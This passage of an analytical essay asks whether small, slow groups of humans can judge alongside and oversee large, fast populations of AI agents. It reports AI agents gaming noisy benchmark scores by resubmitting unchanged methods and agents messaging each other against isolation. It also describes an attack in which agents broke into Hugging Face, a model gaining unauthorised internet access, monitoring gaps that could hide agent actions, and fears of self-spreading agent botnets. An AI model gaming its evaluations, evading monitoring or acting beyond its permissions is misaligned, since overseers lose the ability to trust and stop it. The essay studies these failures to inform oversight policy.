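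More copies can improve judgment if they see different evidence. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that use the same AI model with different inputs to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. A thousand copies that have each read different documents therefore have more information together than a single copy has, even though they would all interpret a given document in much the same way.

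### What could a few people add?

Suppose a thousand copies nearly always agree, so that their vote amounts to one judge who is right 80% of the time. Two people join them, and their errors are independent of the copies' and of each other's. The copies share one vote, and each person gets one.

| How often each person is right | How often the majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% |
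| 70% | 82.6% |
| 60% | 74.4% |

Adding two people who are as accurate as the copies halves the error rate, which another million copies could not do. But if each person is right only 60% of the time, the result is worse than relying on the copies alone. Adding them helps only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time.

A sensible company would give less accurate people less weight. For independent judges, the best weight is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge is right. This is 1.39 for the copies and 0.41 for a person who is right 60% of the time. Four such people could then overrule the copies only if all four disagreed with them. Adding the four would raise accuracy from 80% to 80.5%.

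Hossain and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added five weaker AI judges to six leading ones. On the first dataset, the weaker judges made different mistakes, and the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker judges were right only 66% of the time, and the combined panel did slightly worse than the three strongest models alone, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%. On the second dataset, where the weaker judges were nearly as accurate as the strong ones, the combined panel did slightly better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Each difference amounts to ten or fewer questions, so both are only suggestive.

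This gives enhancement a clearer purpose than it has in research output. Doubling the number of copies doesn't reduce what two accurate people add, because the copies still amount to about one judge, but making each copy more accurate does. If the copies were right 95% of the time, two people with equal votes would each have to be right more than 81% of the time to improve the result. Enhanced people would therefore have to keep up with the accuracy of AI judgment, but not with the number of copies.

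Humans would also have to keep making different mistakes from those of language models. The models learn mostly from human writing, so they probably already share some human misconceptions. Someone who asks an AI for advice before voting also gives up much of her independence.

### Finding the one good attempt

Instead of voting, copies can each submit their own solution to a problem. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. The real figures are lower because copies tend to fail on the same problems, but more attempts still make it more likely that at least one is correct.

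Finding the right answer among the attempts is harder. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 30% agree on one particular wrong answer, a vote will usually choose the wrong one, and more attempts make that more likely. A judge who examines each attempt could do better. Suppose she accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. From a hundred attempts she would accept about 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of what she accepted would be wrong. That proportion would be the same with ten thousand attempts.

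A formal proof checker avoids this problem because it rejects every invalid proof. Without one, the judge is often another AI, which has its own bias. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

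### Two papers that nobody would publish

Research often cannot be checked mechanically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other submission.

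The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing setup and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the problems came from poor judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other was looking for a way to detect when a model's new data differ from its training data. It tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

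Feedback from an AI reviewer didn't fix the agents' papers. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. They can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

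Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some leading members of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat of one experiment, but the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models. Even so, it is hard to see how a thousand copies would have helped if they all dropped their best ideas too early.

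### Twenty-eight researchers against an AI

The same model did much better when it could use a benchmark to see which ideas were good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each agent proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one chip, read the other agents' results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

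For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150. Agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from.

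Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because only the agents could learn from their results. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero, partly because any idea that damaged the model's general abilities automatically scored zero. A person who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

The AI's score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring was noisy, luck alone would put the top score more than two and a half standard deviations of the noise above that method's true quality. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that monitors caught, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. But luck doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the best methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

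The agents' ideas were strikingly similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on the same basic technique, and for power seeking 95% did. This similarity did little harm because the benchmark could still show which version of the technique worked best. It would do more harm if the technique itself were a mistake that the benchmark didn't reveal.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine AI agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't secretly working against its developers. Suppose the odds start even and each paper independently halves the odds that the model is dangerous. Ten papers would reduce the risk to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is, the risk is still about 5%. People share assumptions too.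 Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance thought to carry light, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone could count on such a correction in alignment research, because a developer that wrongly concluded a model was safe might release it before anyone found the error.

### Can developers copy good judgment?

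Patel's essay on automated firms assumes that copying preserves judgment along with every other skill. That seems right, and it matters even if a vote among copies is no more accurate than one copy's judgment. A good human editor can read only a few manuscripts a week, but a thousand copies of an equally good AI editor could read thousands and judge each one as well as the original would. Accuracy can also make up for a lack of independence. One judge who is right 99% of the time is as reliable as a jury of roughly 30 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. But every copy would also make the original's mistakes.

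Trammell accepts that this is a severe limitation at present. He argues that a hundred Einsteins could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who helped to found the theory and argued with Einstein about it for decades. But he expects the limitation to pass. Neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so further training should eventually make teams of AIs more varied in their thinking than human teams.

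The evidence so far shows only that variety doesn't arise automatically. Hossain and colleagues tested two judges trained from the same base model with different random choices during training. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the style of the instructions didn't add variety either. But nobody had trained those judges to disagree. Chen and colleagues tried something closer to Trammell's proposal. They had AI agents come up with methods and accepted only those that an AI judge rated as novel. The agents produced more unusual methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, the new method did much better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy.

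The *TasteVal* measurements of research taste suggest that AI judgment is also improving. Kirgis and colleagues got worse papers from trial runs in which the model did no extended reasoning. They also give a reason not to assume that present weaknesses will last, since nine of eleven collaborators wrongly predicted before the experiment that the agents would get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve. Better judgment will reduce the number of errors, but if the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, the errors that remain will be increasingly common to all models. People who think differently could still help catch those errors if they are good enough to recognise them.

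### Deciding what people want

All these calculations assume that a question has a right answer that doesn't depend on who is voting. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure is such a question, and whether a line of research will lead anywhere is one too, though it fits less neatly. A better judge, human or machine, deserves more weight on such questions.

More copies would not give an AI the right to decide whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool. The AI could predict the cost of each and how many people would use it, perhaps better than anyone on the council. It might even predict how the residents would vote. But the residents get to decide because they will pay for the building and live with it, and a better forecaster doesn't change that. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation although the surgeon knows far more medicine, and a million copies of the surgeon would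 have no more right to overrule the patient than one would.

Many decisions about AI involve both facts and values. In Anthropic's study, people chose which behaviours to correct and which benchmarks to use. An AI might come to judge better than its developers whether a benchmark measures deception, which is a factual question. But how much usefulness to give up for a more honest assistant depends partly on what its users care about, so enhanced people would have no special claim to decide it.

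Human authority over such choices therefore doesn't depend on keeping up with digital minds. But to exercise that authority well, people need to understand their options. If they learn about them only from AI systems that share the same blind spots, they may choose something they don't want.

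## Can a few slow overseers govern a large, fast population of AIs?

Authority over AI systems is of little use to people who can't exercise it in time. If a manager meets once a week with a team of digital minds that think 30 times as fast as she does, each of them has 210 days of thought between meetings. One that misread its instructions at the start could build seven months of plans on the mistake before the next meeting.

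| Time between checks | Thought at 30 times human speed |
|---|---|
| One minute | 30 minutes |
| One hour | 30 hours |
| A night (6 pm to 9 am) | 19 days |
| A weekend (Friday 6 pm to Monday 9 am) | 79 days |
| One week | 210 days |

To meet once for every week of the team's thinking, the manager would have to hold a meeting every 5.6 hours, day and night. A one-hour meeting would take up 30 hours of each digital mind's own time.

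A thousand copies of such a mind together do about 575 years of thinking between weekly meetings, although no single line of thought is longer than 210 days.

The team would get less done than these figures suggest because it would still have to wait for experiments and other people. The gap is widest for work done entirely on computers, including hacking.

### Four kinds of oversight

Overseers can approve each action, review samples of finished work, make decisions at fixed points such as a model's release, or control the computing power the AIs run on. The number and speed of the AIs affect some of these methods much more than others.

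| Kind of oversight | What the overseers' workload depends on | What AIs can do before anyone steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Number of copies and their speed | Nothing |
| Reviewing samples | How much people check, which depends on how rare serious faults are | Carry on until a reviewer finds a fault |
| Deciding at gates | Number of new models | Anything allowed before the gate |
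| Controlling computing power | Number of data centres | Whatever the chips allow |

Approving every action soon becomes impractical. If a person needed ten seconds to approve each of the billion agent decisions that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed in August 2026, the job would take 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for about 17,000 people. A company could ask for approval only when an action looks risky, as a bank might require a second signature only on large payments. But then someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless.

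Sampling needs far fewer people but takes time to find faults. In the earlier example of a serious fault in one of every 10,000 outputs, 38 reviewers took about eight days on average to find the first one. By then, a digital mind running at 30 times human speed would have had about 240 days of thought. That delay may be acceptable for untidy code, which someone can fix later, but not for a leaked password.

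Copying helps overseers when they decide whether to approve a model, because a decision about one file of weights applies to every copy that runs from it. However, tests of a single copy may not show what a thousand copies will do together.

A gate at release also does not control earlier use. A company that checks its models carefully before release may already have used them internally for months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that covers this period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would have companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would let regulators block training, internal use or release.

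Of the ways to oversee AIs, controlling computing power depends least on how many there are or how fast they think. An operator who switches off half the chips roughly halves the work the copies can do, without having to read any of it. But this stops useful work along with harmful work, and someone still has to decide when to do it. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't propose specific thresholds.

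Overseers also can't switch off chips they don't control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Whoever can stop the process sets its pace

A football referee is usually slower than the players, but when he blows the whistle they have to stop. In the same way, an overseer who can make digital minds wait doesn't need to think as fast as they do. If she lets them work for *w* hours and then makes them wait *r* hours while she reviews the results, their average speed falls from *v* to

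*v* × *w*/(*w* + *r*)

AIs running at 30 times human speed do ten days of thinking in eight hours. If their overseer then pauses them for 16 hours while she sleeps, reads the results and decides what to do next, their average speed is 10 times human speed. She can lower the average as far as she likes by extending the pause.

Amodei proposes a rule of this kind for AI research. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, except for safety work. If each generation depended on the one before, a company could produce at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast its models ran.

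Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That would allow up to 26 generations a year. If a generation now takes four months, the wait adds only about 12%. The rule would start to matter if generations took weeks. A company could presumably keep using its previous model during the wait.

Slow overseers can still constrain fast AIs with such rules, but only if they put the rules in place before they are needed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

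The reply about setting the pace is correct only if three conditions hold, and the events of 2026 tested all of them. Someone has to notice a problem in time, the stop has to work, and stopping mustn't give rivals too great an advantage.

### Nine days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, access to its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

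OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
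| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took nine days to identify the source of the attack. In that time, an AI thinking at 30 times human speed would do 270 days' worth of human thinking. About eight weeks had passed since the team first saw the messages in May.

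The people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about those messages. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but they didn't understand its purpose, and the agents had made another within three days of the incident being opened. OpenAI could have stopped the tests but didn't know it had a reason to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

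The delay happened because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and nobody knew that this particular conversation was worth reading, not because there were too many messages. If a person needed 30 seconds for each, the 70,000 messages would take 583 hours, so five people at a time, working around the clock, could have kept up. OpenAI could easily have paid for that.

Requiring approval for each action would probably have prevented the attack, since few reviewers would knowingly let an agent break into another company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Reviewing 17,000 actions at 30 seconds each would have kept three people busy around the clock all weekend. But as with the messages, the reviewers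 would have had to know where to look, or review every agent's actions in the tests.

A gate at release would have made no difference, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release.

Finding out exactly what had happened took longer still. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Reading every message at 30 seconds each would have taken them nearly five weeks, and they also had more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and colleagues thank OpenAI for unusually high usage limits that let them analyse the data quickly. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

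### Did the stop work?

OpenAI began to shut down the tests the same day it received the alert and traced the attack the next day. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the intrusion by 16 July without knowing who was behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

The attack had also lost momentum by itself. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July. If the runs ended because the agents had used up their allotted budgets, a simple limit on computing power slowed the attack when human attention had not. Such a limit works even when nobody has noticed a problem. It wasn't enough here, because other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own networks until 19 July.

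OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety.

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

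The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds two reasons for caution. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about incidents of unauthorised activity by its agents. It was finding these incidents through a review it began after the July attack.

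This record can be read hopefully, as a case of slow humans governing fast machines, because OpenAI shut down its agents and paused training until people decided to resume it. A less hopeful reading is that people stopped the agents only after the agents had broken into another company, and a second model still got online two months later despite the new precautions.

Both readings seem right to me... 

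as far as they go. OpenAI's power to stop its agents held up much better than its ability to notice that it should. The late stop was good enough because the damage was small.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If the agents were running on other people's machines, switching off the developer's chips wouldn't stop them, so overseers who noticed late might be unable to stop them.

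### Stopping before anything goes wrong

Later in the year, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

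Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a good argument for the delay, but it also shows how many flaws had built up while the company worked at full speed. Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious the flaws were.

A six-week delay would offset only a small part of the speedup that AI may be bringing to research. According to The Straits Times, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At twice the old pace, a company that stopped all research for six weeks would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress in a year. To get back to the old pace, it would have to stop for half the year. Anthropic delayed only one training run, so the effect on its overall progress was probably smaller.

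Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. If AI capacity doubled every four months, enhancing all human research tenfold to hundredfold would gain about the same amount of time. Delaying those models would provide that time without the wait for enhanced children to grow up.

### What stopping costs

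Game theorists would call the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down. But a company that carries on will pull ahead of a rival that slows and keep level with one that doesn't, so both carry on. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it in a six-week delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that such a delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

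His September essay proposed a three-step solution. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

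Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they developed from the public. Withholding releases would not have stopped the July attack.

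Six METR researchers have had this access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The company had about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform in August, or about 5,000 per evaluator. Six people can't watch that many agents, but they can check whether the company follows its own procedures, a job that doesn't grow with the number of copies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will have much effect unless someone can act on the results.

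The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it does is evidence of competitive pressure. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He may have other reasons for starting small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

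The American government has used a similar argument against any slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said, according to Axios. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to agree.

Many people inside the AI companies want at least the option of slowing down. A July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would require. It didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further. He compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies had to coordinate to survive.

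OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped in 2026 without a law requiring it, so competition hasn't made stopping impossible. But OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic's delay lasted weeks. Neither shows that a company could sustain a year-long stop while its rivals carried on.

### What better overseers would have changed

Faster thinking would have saved OpenAI very little time in July. Nine days passed between the break-in and the discovery of its source, and eight of them came before the alert. The investigation then took about a day, so people who thought ten times as fast could have saved most of that day at best.

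Better judgment might have helped much more. A more perceptive member of the team that saw the messages in May might have realised what they meant. Before letting the tests resume, the people who repaired the system in July might have asked why the agents were using it so heavily. More capable engineers might also have found some of the flaws before the agents did.

No increase in intelligence would have given the July team information that their colleagues hadn't passed on, or removed the companies' reasons to race. Cleverer negotiators might design an agreement that is easier to verify, but China and the United States would still have to want an agreement.

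OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and is putting more computing power into automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning. An automatic monitor can stop an agent before a person has looked at the case, so people have to review only the cases it stops. If a monitor wrongly stopped one decision in 100,000, a billion decisions a month would produce about 320 false alarms a day. Ten people working eight-hour days could investigate them all, at 15 minutes each.

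Those ten people would depend on the monitor to catch real problems, and a monitor built from a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches. Enhanced overseers would be most useful for finding those blind spots and deciding when the monitor should stop an agent. They could do this at human speed, as long as the agents weren't already running without the safeguards.
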